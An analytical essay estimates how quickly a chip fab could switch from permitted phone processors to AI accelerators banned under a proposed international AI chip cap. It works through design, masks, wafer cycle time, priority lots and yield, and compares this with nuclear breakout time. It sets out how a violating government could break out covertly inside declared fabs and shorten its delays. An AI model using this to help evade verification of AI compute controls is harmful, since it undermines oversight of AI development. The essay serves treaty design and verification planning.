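# How quickly a chip fab could switch from permitted chips to capped AI accelerators

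## What a cap on AI chips would forbid, and what breakout means

A semiconductor fab is a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The most advanced fabs make processors for phones, PCs and network equipment, as well as AI accelerators, the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. Fabs use largely the same machines for all of these products and mainly change the pattern that the machines print.

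Some proposals for international control of AI would limit how many AI accelerators the world makes but leave other chips alone. A government that accepted such a cap would still have fabs and engineers making permitted chips, such as phone processors, and could later switch them to the capped accelerators. The value of the cap therefore depends on how long the switch would take and how many accelerators the fabs could then make. Nuclear arms control has a similar problem, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and analysts there measure the danger by breakout time.

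### From design to finished chip

To design a chip, engineers work out its logic, turn it into a layout of transistors and wires, and check the result by simulation. At tapeout they hand the finished design to the manufacturer. A specialized shop then makes the mask set, the patterned plates through which light prints each layer of the chip. Each mask set works for only one design.

In the fab, each wafer goes through much the same cycle repeatedly. One machine lays down a thin film and another coats it with a light-sensitive material. A lithography scanner prints one mask's pattern, and etching tools cut that pattern into the film. The early rounds build the transistors and the later ones build the metal wiring above them. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD count of more than one thousand process steps. Most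 of these steps have to happen in order, so extra machines let a fab process more wafers at once but do little to finish the first one sooner.

A finished wafer holds dozens or hundreds of identical dies, each of which will become a chip. Technicians test the dies, cut the wafer apart and send the good ones to packaging, which gives each die its housing and electrical connections. They then test the packaged chips a final time. Accelerators need advanced packaging, a more demanding process that joins large processor dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in other companies' fabs. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most of the world's advanced chips, calls its main advanced packaging method CoWoS. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, no alternative exists at comparable scale or yield (the share of units that work).

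A fab that switched from phone processors to accelerators could therefore keep the middle of this chain unchanged. It would need a different design and masks at the start, and HBM and advanced packaging at the end.

### What the draft agreement permits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a possible treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned large training runs, moved clusters of accelerators into monitored facilities and tracked new accelerators from the fab onward.

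Article II defines "advanced computer chips" as all chips made on the 28-nanometer process node, a generation of manufacturing technology from around 2011, or on a newer one. This covers nearly every current phone and PC processor. "AI chips" are advanced chips designed primarily for AI computation, though the term may also cover other hardware that could be repurposed for it. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition to a future annex and concede that no clear line separates AI chips from the rest.

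The proposed rule is based on computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 accelerator, which is 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility, whatever its chips were designed for. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 of them match roughly 50 to 160 PCs.

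Counting clusters works for chips in use but helps much less at the fab, where someone has to decide whether a wafer counts toward the cap before its chips are connected to anything. Scher and colleagues think accelerators are easy to distinguish from other chips in practice, for now, because they have large amounts of HBM and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices, and smartphone chips look different. That seems right for finished products, but the HBM joins the processor only at packaging, so on the wafer the evidence is the layout of the die.

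The draft allows a cap on AI chip production but does not require one. Article VI is mostly about monitoring. Companies could keep making accelerators as long as the coalition's technical body could track them, and production would stop only at plants where tracking was impossible. Under paragraph 7, the Executive Council, the coalition's governing body, "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips" to prevent a build-up of capacity that would permit rapid breakout. The limits should allow for the replacement of aging chips and for modest expansion, but the draft gives no number. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would act by consensus, so either could block a cap. An earlier web version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has no such paragraph, and MIRI's own summary of Article VI mentions only monitoring.

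So the production cap is a power held in reserve, and its form is undecided. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists two possibilities, a maximum number of chips or a rule that fabs may make only authorized designs. The choice would affect how easily a fab could break the cap. Under a numerical quota, some fabs would go on making accelerators legally. They would already have a working design, a mask set and experienced staff, and could break the cap by starting more wafers. A fab that had made only phone processors would have much more to do first.

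Paragraph 6 would let member states freely trade non-AI advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, among themselves. Transfers of equipment for making AI chips would need the council's consensus. But the same lithography scanner can print both kinds of chip, and Scher and colleagues note that some of the processes used to make AI chips are also used to make smartphone chips. The draft doesn't make clear which of the two rules would cover the scanner. Article VIII would also restrict the design of faster or more efficient accelerators, but a violator could still use existing designs.

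A limit on annual output leaves fabs with the capacity to exceed it. Even a ban on all new AI chips, the stricter alternative that Scher and colleagues discuss, would require someone to check that the remaining fabs made only non-AI chips.

### Enrichment and the origin of breakout time

The assay of uranium is its share of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a nuclear explosion. Natural uranium has an assay below 1 percent, reactor fuel usually 3 to 5 percent, and weapon-grade material normally 90 percent or above. Uranium at 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched (HEU). To raise the assay, operators feed uranium hexafluoride gas into a fast-spinning centrifuge. The heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Operators therefore connect many centrifuges in a cascade, where each stage enriches the output of the one before.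 The depleted gas is called tails. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains that the same equipment can enrich uranium to 5 percent or to 90 percent, depending only on how operators run it.

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, a think tank, gives figures from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. Producing one kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 170 SWU from natural uranium, 63 from uranium already at 3.67 percent, and fewer than 18 from uranium at 19.75 percent, assuming tails of 0.4 percent. A country with a stock of low-enriched uranium (LEU) has therefore already, and legally, done much of the enrichment needed for a bomb.

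Breakout time is the time a country would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. That amount is usually taken to be the International Atomic Energy Agency's "significant quantity", which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, though some analysts count 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium instead. Breakout time became widely known through the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020) describes how members of Congress judged the deal by it. Estimates were two to three months before an interim agreement in 2013. The deal's limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks raised them to about twelve months, in line with the White House's stated aim of at least a year.

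The Arms Control Association is nonetheless wary of breakout time, because it measures capacity but not intent. It also leaves out the work of turning uranium into a usable weapon, which former US officials have put at about a year. A single untested bomb has limited military value, so a government that broke out would probably want several. These objections also apply to chips. Much work remains between producing accelerators and having a trained AI model, and the first accelerator off the line is almost useless by itself.

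Scher and colleagues use "breakout" more broadly, for an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone can stop it. For fabs, the narrower nuclear sense is more useful. In that sense, breakout is the use of permitted facilities to make the forbidden product, and breakout time ends when a quantity that matters is finished. This definition leaves out the accelerators a government already has in monitored data centers, which it could seize faster than it could make new ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips shorten the delay their agreement would provide. New production determines how far a violator could expand beyond that stock.

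### Covert and open breakout

In an open breakout, a government stops pretending to comply and converts its facilities as fast as it can. It might expel the inspectors or withdraw by the rules, which in the MIRI draft require twelve months' notice. In a covert breakout, the government appears to comply for as long as possible, and the secrecy usually slows the conversion.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, described two quieter routes for Iran in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015). In a "creep-out", Iran slowly exceeds its limits, for instance by letting its stock of low-enriched uranium (LEU) grow. In a "sneak-out", it uses secret plants, perhaps fed with LEU from a declared one. Analysts of Iran have mostly worried about the secret plants. The Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks weapons proliferation, reports that Western intelligence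 agencies have long agreed that Iran would build a bomb at secret sites, because diverting inspected ones would risk early detection and invite an attack.

A secret fab is not a realistic option for advanced chips today, and *How to Catch a GPU* rules one out for frontier accelerators because of its size and complexity. A covert breakout would have to take place inside a declared fab, with the forbidden wafers moving among permitted ones. In the chip version of creep-out, a fab with a legal quota of accelerators would make somewhat more than it reports.

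### Fixed delay and production rate

The time to any quantity of the forbidden product has two parts:

$$T(Q) = D + \frac{Q}{R}$$

Here *Q* is the quantity, *D* is the fixed delay between the decision to switch and the first finished unit, and *R* is the production rate after that. The relation applies equally well to centrifuges and fabs, but they differ in which term is larger.

For centrifuges it is the second. Henderson considers a plant with a capacity of 6,000 SWU a year and a feed of 19.75 percent enriched uranium. At 17.7 SWU per kilogram, it could make about 338 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium in a year, or twelve significant quantities, one a month. That calculation includes no fixed delay and assumes perfect performance. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) adjusts its estimate for the inefficiencies of Iran's cascades.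 For February 2020, it estimates that producing 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium would take 3.1 months of enrichment, or about 3.5 months with set-up. Set-up, the fixed delay, was therefore about 0.4 months, a little over a tenth of the total.

In a fab, the first term, *D*, matters much more. It covers designing the chip and making the masks, unless these already exist, then running the first wafers through every process step, then packaging and testing. The fab has no working accelerators until all of this is done. After that, they arrive in bulk, because each wafer carries many dies and more wafers follow close behind. *R* is then the number of good dies per month, or fewer if the supply of HBM or packaging limits output.

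The balance also depends on *Q*. The two terms are equal when *Q* = *D* × *R*, which is the amount the plant could make in a period as long as its fixed delay. In Albright and Burkhard's case, this is about 3 kilograms of uranium, an eighth of what they count as enough for one bomb. In a fab with a delay of many months, it would be many months' output.

There is no agreed value of *Q* for accelerators. The MIRI draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit. On the same assumptions, about 390 H100s would reach it in a month. But Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous, and they estimate that frontier development needs thousands of chips. The largest data centers hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. A reasonable *Q* could lie anywhere between these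 figures.

The formula simplifies by treating *R* as constant. Albright and Burkhard assumed that Iran would reinstall stored centrifuges during the breakout, so a second bomb's worth, given enough LEU, would take less time than the first. Similarly, a fab's yield on a new design usually starts low and improves.

Which term dominates matters for drafting a cap. Doubling the number of centrifuges in the 2020 case would have cut the total from 3.5 months to a little under two, which is why the Iran deal concentrated on machines and uranium stocks. In a hypothetical case where a fab had a fixed delay of eight months and then needed two more to reach *Q*, doubling its output would save one month out of ten, while having a finished design and mask set ready in advance could save several.

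## Designing the accelerator and making its masks

How long a fab needs to get an accelerator design and its masks depends on whether the government decides to switch when there is no design, a finished design without masks, or both. Most advanced fabs make chips that other companies design, so the design work can happen elsewhere while the fab keeps making phone processors.

### Designing from scratch

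Chip architects first decide how much computing, memory and networking the chip needs and how the parts fit together. Engineers then describe the circuits in code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies what data moves where at each tick of the chip's clock. They test this code in simulation (verification) and adjust the chip's layout until every signal arrives in time (timing closure).

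Estimates of the usual design time vary, partly because they count from different starting points. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives 1.5 to 2 years for a specialized chip designed from scratch. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives 2 to 3 years from concept to tapeout for a high-performance chip on a leading-edge node.

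OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom went much faster with Jalapeño, an accelerator for running large language models. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the two companies had gone from initial design to tapeout in nine months, which it believes is a record for advanced high-performance chips of this type.

In a talk at the Hot Chips conference, OpenAI's engineers counted the nine months from the first RTL, which came well into the project. Their timeline put the architecture concept in late 2024, according to ServeTheHome's live coverage, *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, date the tapeout to November 2025, so the RTL work must have begun around February of that year. They also count about 16 months from the first hiring, in mid-2024, to tapeout. A government with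 no design team would have to use the 16 months as its comparison.

OpenAI may have had more of a head start than that. In February 2025, about when the nine months began, Reuters reported that OpenAI was already finalizing a chip design. The team had about 40 people, and the chip was supposed to train models as well as run them, according to Data Center Dynamics. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out that Jalapeño isn't designed for training. Perhaps OpenAI dropped or reworked an earlier design, or Reuters's sources overstated how far along the design was. OpenAI calls Jalapeño a blank-slate design.

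Broadcom also had advantages that a newcomer would lack. It reuses its own logic across different customers' chips, which Tom's Hardware suggests is one reason for the speed. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* says Broadcom had also spent a decade developing advanced packaging, much of it for Google's accelerators. Its analyst, Brendan Burke, thinks the schedule would stretch back toward the industry norm without Broadcom, OpenAI's knowledge of its own models or its AI design tools. That seems right for a country starting from nothing. A country whose companies already design phone processors would have experienced engineers and some reusable circuits, though probably not the connections to HBM or the fast links between accelerators.

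### How much AI shortens the design

OpenAI's models did part of the design work. Richard Ho, who leads its hardware program, has described engineers starting hundreds of AI agents to run verification, timing closure and area reduction overnight. Other agents read the logs, look for the cause of a failure and adjust the settings for the next run. Futurum Group says human labor is normally the bottleneck in this part of the schedule. OpenAI also credits AI with shrinking Jalapeño's matrix-multiplication unit by 10 percent.

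Individual design tasks have sped up far more than whole projects. For example, each manufacturing process needs its own version of the cell library, the set of small ready-made circuits engineers use to build a chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, adapting the library used to take eight Nvidia engineers ten months, and AI now does it overnight on a single GPU. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, still thinks AI is a long way from designing a processor without human input.

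A violator could save time by starting from an existing accelerator design made for another company's process. It could keep the architecture and much of the RTL, but it would have to redo the physical design because its own fab couldn't use the original layout unchanged. Automated porting would make this quicker.

The startup Architect Labs has gone further on the early stages. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company's AI system produced the RTL, verification material, drivers and other software for a small accelerator in under two weeks. The accelerator runs language models on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. The company therefore didn't have to lay out a new die, make masks or fabricate a chip, so the two weeks are not comparable with OpenAI's nine months. However, they suggest that the RTL stage could become quite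 short.

OpenAI did its design work in 2025 with the models available then, and newer models would probably do more of it. A cap on new accelerators would not by itself make those models unavailable. Nine months is a reasonable estimate today for a strong team that has settled on an architecture, but I don't expect that figure to hold for long, so a treaty should not depend on it.

### Making the masks

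Once a design is finished, the mask shop starts with data preparation. Light blurs the finest shapes when it projects them onto the wafer, so software distorts the pattern and adds tiny extra features to compensate. The software then converts the pattern into instructions for an electron-beam writer, which draws it on a coated plate about six inches square. After developing and etching the plate, technicians inspect it and repair small defects by removing stray material or filling gaps. Any flaw they miss can recur on every wafer the fab prints with that mask.

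The eBeam Initiative, an industry group, has surveyed mask makers about how long masks take to make. In 2017, average turnaround ranged from about 7 to 13 days per mask, depending on the node. The most recent public average seems to be from the 2019 survey, in which 11 companies reported on nearly 600,000 masks. Turnaround averaged 11 days for nodes from 7 up to 11 nanometers, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

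Current accelerators use newer nodes, which rely more on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for their finest layers. EUV masks probably take somewhat longer to make than the older optical type. Semiconductor Digest (2022) reported that 70 percent of industry figures surveyed that year expected EUV masks to still be slower to make in 2024 than the most advanced optical masks. This forecast did not include a number of days.

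Writing the pattern takes up little of the 11 days. An older single-beam writer needed about 30 hours for a complex mask, and Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2017 that a new machine with 262,144 beams could write one in 10. Multi-beam machines averaged 12.14 hours in the 2020 survey (TMCnet, 2020). Data preparation took a little over 21 hours at the 10- and 7-nanometer nodes in 2017. The remaining time goes to processing, inspection, repair, shipping and presumably a lot of waiting, so a shop that put one urgent mask set ahead of all other work could probably finish in less than 11 days.

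No public survey seems to give the turnaround for a whole mask set, but it can be roughly estimated. A set for the 7- to 11-nanometer nodes had 76 masks on average in 2017, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey*. At 12.14 hours per mask, one machine would write the set in 38 days, and five machines would write it in about 8. The other steps, which the shop can carry out on many masks at once, would add about ten days, bringing the total to seven weeks with one machine or two and a half weeks with five.

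Rejected masks add more time. In the 2020 survey, 91 percent of EUV masks were good. If a set had 20 EUV masks and each succeeded or failed independently, the chance of making all 20 correctly the first time would be 0.91²⁰, or about 15 percent. The shop would probably have to remake one or two, which would take roughly another 11 days.

However, the fab can start before the full set of masks arrives, because it needs the masks for the transistor layers first and those for the upper wiring weeks later. If the mask shop delivers them in that order, the first wafers can start after about two weeks.

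### When the first tapeout fails

Simulation doesn't catch every error. Engineers may have missed a mistake in the logic, or a signal may arrive too late on real silicon. A correct design can also be hard to manufacture, so that too few dies on each wafer work. The designers then have to find the cause, change the layout and order new masks for the affected layers. If the change involves only the upper wiring, the fab can finish wafers it set aside after building their transistors. If the change involves the transistors, the fab has to start new wafers.

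Nvidia had to make such a correction in 2024 to Blackwell, then its newest generation of accelerators. It changed a mask to improve the yield, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said no functional changes were necessary. Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia's Blackwell fix to bust out billions in Q4* reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that initial production slipped about three months, from the middle of the third quarter to the middle of the fourth. Nvidia didn't confirm that figure, but it scheduled the production ramp for its fourth quarter. The mask may not account for the whole delay, because the estimate compares two different versions of the product and analysts had also raised concerns about Blackwell's new packaging method.

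A government rushing to violate the limits might have kept using the original masks and accepted fewer good dies per wafer, rather than wait for the corrected version. Nvidia had already shipped working samples to customers in the second quarter, before that version went into production. A yield problem can therefore lower the production rate *R* in the breakout-time formula without lengthening the fixed delay *D*. An error that stops the chip from working does lengthen *D*, because it has to be fixed before production can start.

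Similarly, the first version of Jalapeño worked well enough to run several large models, yet a revised version was already in the fab by August 2026. Shan and colleagues expect the revision to deliver about 25 percent more performance per watt. A violator could do without that gain, though it is worth having for a company with limited electricity.

### From tapeout to finished chip

Reuters reported in early 2025 that a typical tapeout costs tens of millions of dollars and that the first finished chips usually arrive about six months later, though a customer can pay extra to get them sooner. TechNode's account of the report doesn't list the steps included, but the six months must cover everything from mask making to packaging, with wafer processing taking the largest share. Adding separate estimates for masks or packaging would therefore count those steps twice.

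Jalapeño's schedule is roughly consistent with this. Shan and colleagues report that by late August 2026, OpenAI had spent about three months testing real chips, so the first ones must have arrived around May, six months after the November tapeout. However, ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI's own timeline showed the company's coding model running in early 2026. If it was running on real chips, they arrived only two to four months after tapeout.

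The six months end with a few samples. OpenAI then had to test them, adapt its software and qualify the chip for production. It was still doing this work in August, according to its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). It planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026, about 13 months after tapeout. Shan and colleagues expect most of the output scheduled for 2027 to come late that year.

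A violator could shorten this by starting thousands of wafers as soon as the masks arrived, without waiting for samples. If the design worked, large numbers of chips would follow soon after the first. If it didn't, the fab would have to scrap many of those wafers and would also have lost months of permitted production. Waiting for samples is safer but takes longer, because the production wafers then have to go through the fab after the samples do.

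### The delay from each starting point

The table combines these figures. It assumes that the first design works and that HBM and packaging are available when the dies are ready.

| Starting point | Time to tapeout | Tapeout to first finished chip | Fixed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No design, usual pace | 18 to 36 months | about 6 months | 24 to 42 months |
| No design, Jalapeño's pace, team still to hire | about 16 months | about 6 months | about 22 months |
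| No design, Jalapeño's pace, team and architecture ready | about 9 months | about 6 months | about 15 months |
| Finished design, no masks | none | about 6 months | about 6 months |
| Finished design and masks | none | about 4.5 to 5.5 months | about 4.5 to 5.5 months |

The last row leaves out mask making, which saves two to seven weeks, depending on whether the fab would otherwise have started with the first masks or waited for the full set. A finished design saves far more, at least nine months. Masks that have already produced working accelerators also remove most of the risk of a correction. With an untried design, a correction like Blackwell's could add about three months, and an error that forced the fab to start again could add six or more. Priority, whether paid for or ordered, would shorten the times in every row, mostly by reducing how long wafers wait in the fab.

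## Processing the wafers

Most of the six months between tapeout and the first finished chip goes to processing wafers. A fab that already makes phone processors could usually start on accelerators without buying or moving any machines.

### Switching products within a node

A process node determines most of what happens to a wafer, including the order of the steps, the materials, the temperatures and the smallest shapes the fab can print. The chip design determines the patterns and a few other details, such as the number of wiring layers. A fab that makes phone processors on a node and has an accelerator design for the same node therefore needs only new masks and some adjusted settings to switch.

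Wafers move through the fab in lots, usually of 25, in sealed carriers that run on overhead rails. When a lot reaches a machine, the fab's software identifies the product and loads its recipe, the machine's settings for that step. A scanner also needs that product's mask. The next lot can be a different product with a different mask, so accelerator lots can travel among lots of phone chips from the start. Engineers would still want to run a few trial lots, because a pattern's density affects how evenly etching and polishing remove material from the wafer.

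TSMC already mixes products in this way. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that phone, AI, automotive and other customers all use its 3-nanometer technologies. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said much the same of ordinary processors (CPUs), graphics processors and custom accelerators, and added that TSMC works with customers to allocate wafers among them. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that as phone demand weakens, the freed 3-nanometer capacity goes straight to AI chips.

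Accelerators don't need the newest node, either. In April 2024, Wei agreed with an analyst that most of them were on 5- or 4-nanometer technology, a generation behind phones. (TSMC's 4-nanometer process is a refinement of its 5-nanometer one.) The Decoder lists accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD that are moving to 3 nanometers in 2026. A violator with phone capacity on the 5- or 3-nanometer node could therefore make accelerators on that same node, provided it had a design for it. Those two nodes represent a lot of capacity. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that they brought in 61 percent of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

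### Converting a line to another node

Moving a line to a newer node takes much longer because some of the machines have to change. TSMC began converting 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer work in 2024, and Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that it was still doing so in October 2026. TSMC also speaks of "flexible capacity support" among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer nodes. It hasn't explained how this works, but it probably sends some wafers to another node's machines for the less demanding steps.

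Wccftech's *TSMC Reportedly Converting Its 4nm Node Capacity Into 3nm Chip Production Lines* says that 80 to 90 percent of the equipment for 4-nanometer chips also works for 3-nanometer ones, but that TSMC expects the conversion to take 6 to 12 months. This is a trade-press report, and TSMC doesn't seem to have published its own figure, but the duration is plausible. A line that lacks a tenth of its tools can't finish a wafer, so technicians have to install and connect the missing machines, then run test wafers until every machine gives consistent results.

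TSMC may also find switching easier than most chipmakers would. In the *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024), Wei said that its 5- and 3-nanometer fabs are adjacent and connected, but warned that not every node can be converted this way. TSMC expected that converting 5-nanometer lines to 3-nanometer work would lower its gross margin by one or two percentage points in the second half of 2024, which would be unlikely to deter a government in a hurry. It had no firm plan at the time to convert 7-nanometer lines to 5-nanometer work, mainly because it expected demand for 7-nanometer chips to recover.

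Building new capacity is usually slower still. TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab by April 2026 but expects production only in the third quarter of 2027, at least 14 months later. Its newest fab in Tainan, announced in October 2026, should start production in the first half of 2028. Expanding an existing site can be faster. The newsletter Global Semi Research forecasts that one expansion in Taiwan will receive its equipment in early 2027, begin production around the middle of the year, and then take up to a year to reach its full 25,000 wafers a month.

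Conversion matters most to a violator whose phone chips are on an older node, or whose only accelerator design is for a newer one. Even then, it could convert the line while its engineers designed the chip. If they reached tapeout in nine months, as OpenAI and Broadcom did, a conversion of 6 to 12 months would add three months at most. If the design were already finished, the conversion would add its full 6 to 12 months, and redoing the layout for the existing node might be quicker.

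### How long a wafer spends in the fab

Engineers often estimate cycle time, the time from entering the fab to leaving it, by multiplying the number of mask layers by the average days per layer. Each layer needs roughly the same round of steps, so the estimate works fairly well:

$$\text{cycle time} = \text{mask layers} \times \text{days per layer}$$

The best-known figures are from 2017, when Semiconductor Engineering reported that each layer took 1 to 1.5 days on average and 0.8 days at best. At about one day per layer, it expected cycle times of 80 to 85 days at 7 nanometers and perhaps 100 days at 5 nanometers. These figures are outdated because they assumed that fabs would print each of the finest layers with several optical exposures. Today's fabs use EUV light for many of those layers and often need only one exposure. An ASML executive predicted at the time that EUV could save at least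 a month at 7 nanometers.

Few newer figures are public because fabs treat cycle times as trade secrets. EmbeddedRelated, an engineering site, compares several sources and estimates one to two days per layer, probably closer to two. It also quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association, which in 2021 put the average cycle time at about 12 weeks, and at 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

For a current 5- or 3-nanometer chip, 80 mask layers is a reasonable assumption, close to the average of 76 that mask makers reported in 2017 for somewhat older nodes. At 1.5 days per layer:

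$$80 \times 1.5 = 120 \text{ days}$$

This is about 17 weeks, in the middle of the association's range for advanced processes. Processing would take 80 days at one day per layer and 160 days at two. The 17-week estimate also agrees with the six months from tapeout to finished chip. If the fab starts when the first masks arrive, two weeks after tapeout, then spends four months on the wafers and another six weeks on packaging and testing (the association's figure for ordinary chips), the total is about six months.

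In April 2024, Wei expected TSMC's new 2-nanometer node to start production in the last quarter of 2025 and bring in meaningful revenue around the end of March 2026. That implies a gap of three to six months, which he attributed to cycle time and the steps after the fab. Production started on schedule, and the node first appeared in TSMC's revenue breakdown in the second quarter of 2026, at 3 percent. Cycle times are usually longest when a process is new, so a mature node should be somewhat faster.

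Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives cycle time in another way:

$$\text{cycle time} = \frac{\text{wafers in process}}{\text{wafers started per month}}$$

If a fab holds 12,000 lots and starts 4,000 a month, a lot takes three months on average. This holds for any steady flow, whatever happens inside the fab. TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity should reach 180,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026). At that rate, with a cycle time of four months, TSMC would have about 720,000 unfinished 3-nanometer wafers in its fabs at any moment. A single line that starts 25,000 wafers a month would hold 100,000, or 4,000 lots.

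On the day a government decided to break the cap, the line would be full of phone wafers at every stage of processing. If the fab let them finish and started only accelerators from then on, phone chips would keep coming out at the usual rate for about four months, and the accelerators would come out only after them.

Little's law also applies to money, so TSMC's accounts allow a rough check of the cycle time. The company reported 82 days of inventory for the third quarter of 2026, which means its stock had cost as much as the goods it sold in 82 days. On average, perhaps half of an unfinished wafer's final cost has already been spent. If the inventory were all unfinished wafers, the cycle time would be about 164 days. But TSMC also stocks materials and finished chips, and the figure includes its older, simpler nodes. The check therefore makes 120 days for an advanced chip plausible but doesn't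 confirm it.

### Why wafers wait, and what priority gains

Wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting for machines. Part of the delay comes from moving wafers in lots. A scanner may need only a minute per wafer, but the first wafer can't leave until the whole lot is done, which can take 45 minutes. Most of the delay comes from queues, which grow sharply as the machines get busier.

In the simplest textbook queue, lots arrive at random at one machine and take varying amounts of time. The average wait is then

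$$W = t \times \frac{u}{1-u}$$

where *t* is the average processing time and *u* is the share of time the machine is busy. With a processing time of one hour, a lot waits one hour on average if the machine is busy half the time, but nine hours if it is busy 90 percent of the time. A nearly full machine has little spare time in which to catch up after a breakdown or a bunch of arrivals. Fab owners accept the waiting because idle machines cost them more. TSMC named higher utilization as one reason for its rising margins in both of the first two quarters of 2026.

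A priority lot, which engineers often call a hot lot, goes to the front of every queue. The table applies the same simple model to a machine that is busy 90 percent of the time and takes an average of one hour to process a lot. A priority lot still waits for any lot already in the machine to finish.

| Share of lots with priority | Average wait of priority lots | Average wait of other lots |
|---|---|---|
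| 0% | none exist | 9.0 hours |
| 10% | 1.0 hour | 9.9 hours |
| 50% | 1.6 hours | 16.4 hours |
| 90% | 4.7 hours | 47.4 hours |
| 100% | 9.0 hours | none exist |

When only a few lots have priority, they wait much less and hardly slow the others. As more lots get priority, they increasingly wait for one another. When every lot has it, the average wait is back at nine hours, because priority changes the order of the queue but doesn't make the machine any faster.

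Suppose a lot's 120 days in a whole fab consist of 40 days of processing and 80 of waiting. If priority shortened the waiting as much as in the 10 percent row, the lot would finish in about 49 days. Real fabs have hundreds of machines with different loads, so this is only an illustration, but finishing in two months instead of four seems plausible. It would also fit OpenAI's timeline for Jalapeño, which suggests the first chips may have arrived two to four months after tapeout.

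Priority would therefore let a violator get and test its first accelerators about two months sooner. It would help much less with the bulk of production, once accelerators filled the fab. In the formula for breakout time, priority shortens the fixed delay *D* for the first units and leaves the production rate *R* unchanged.

The violator could keep much of the gain by starting fewer wafers. EmbeddedRelated points out that lowering the production rate easily brings cycle time close to its minimum, though fab owners don't like doing it. If the machines were busy 70 percent of the time instead of 90, the average wait in the model would fall from 9 hours to 2.3. On the same assumptions, every lot would finish in about 61 days rather than 120, but output would drop by 22 percent.

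Whether running the fab below capacity is worthwhile depends on how many chips the violator wants. The fab running below capacity has a head start of 59 days, and one running at full capacity catches up after producing about seven months' worth of wafers at its normal rate. A government that needed fewer wafers than that would finish sooner by running its fab below capacity. If packaging or memory limited its output anyway, it would lose nothing by starting fewer wafers.

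In an open breakout, a government could also clear the queues by pulling unfinished phone wafers off the line and storing them. The first accelerators would then pass through a nearly empty fab, and later ones would take longer as it filled up again. Some of the stored wafers would be ruined, because certain steps have to follow each other within a few hours. A government that wanted the fab to look normal couldn't do this, and could only prioritize a modest number of accelerator lots.

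### Why large dies yield worse

Tiny particles and flaws in the process leave defects scattered across every wafer, and a single one in the wrong place can ruin a die. A large die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is

$$Y = e^{-Ad}$$

where *A* is the area of the die and *d* is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter.

A phone processor covers about 1 square centimeter. The processor die of an Nvidia H100 covers slightly more than 8, close to the largest area a scanner can print in one exposure. A standard 300-millimeter wafer fits roughly 640 dies of 1 square centimeter or 64 dies of 8 square centimeters. Fabs rarely publish their defect densities, so the table uses three assumed values for an advanced node.

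| Defects per square centimeter | Yield of a 1 cm² phone die | Yield of an 8 cm² accelerator die | Good accelerator dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 43 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 29 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 13 |

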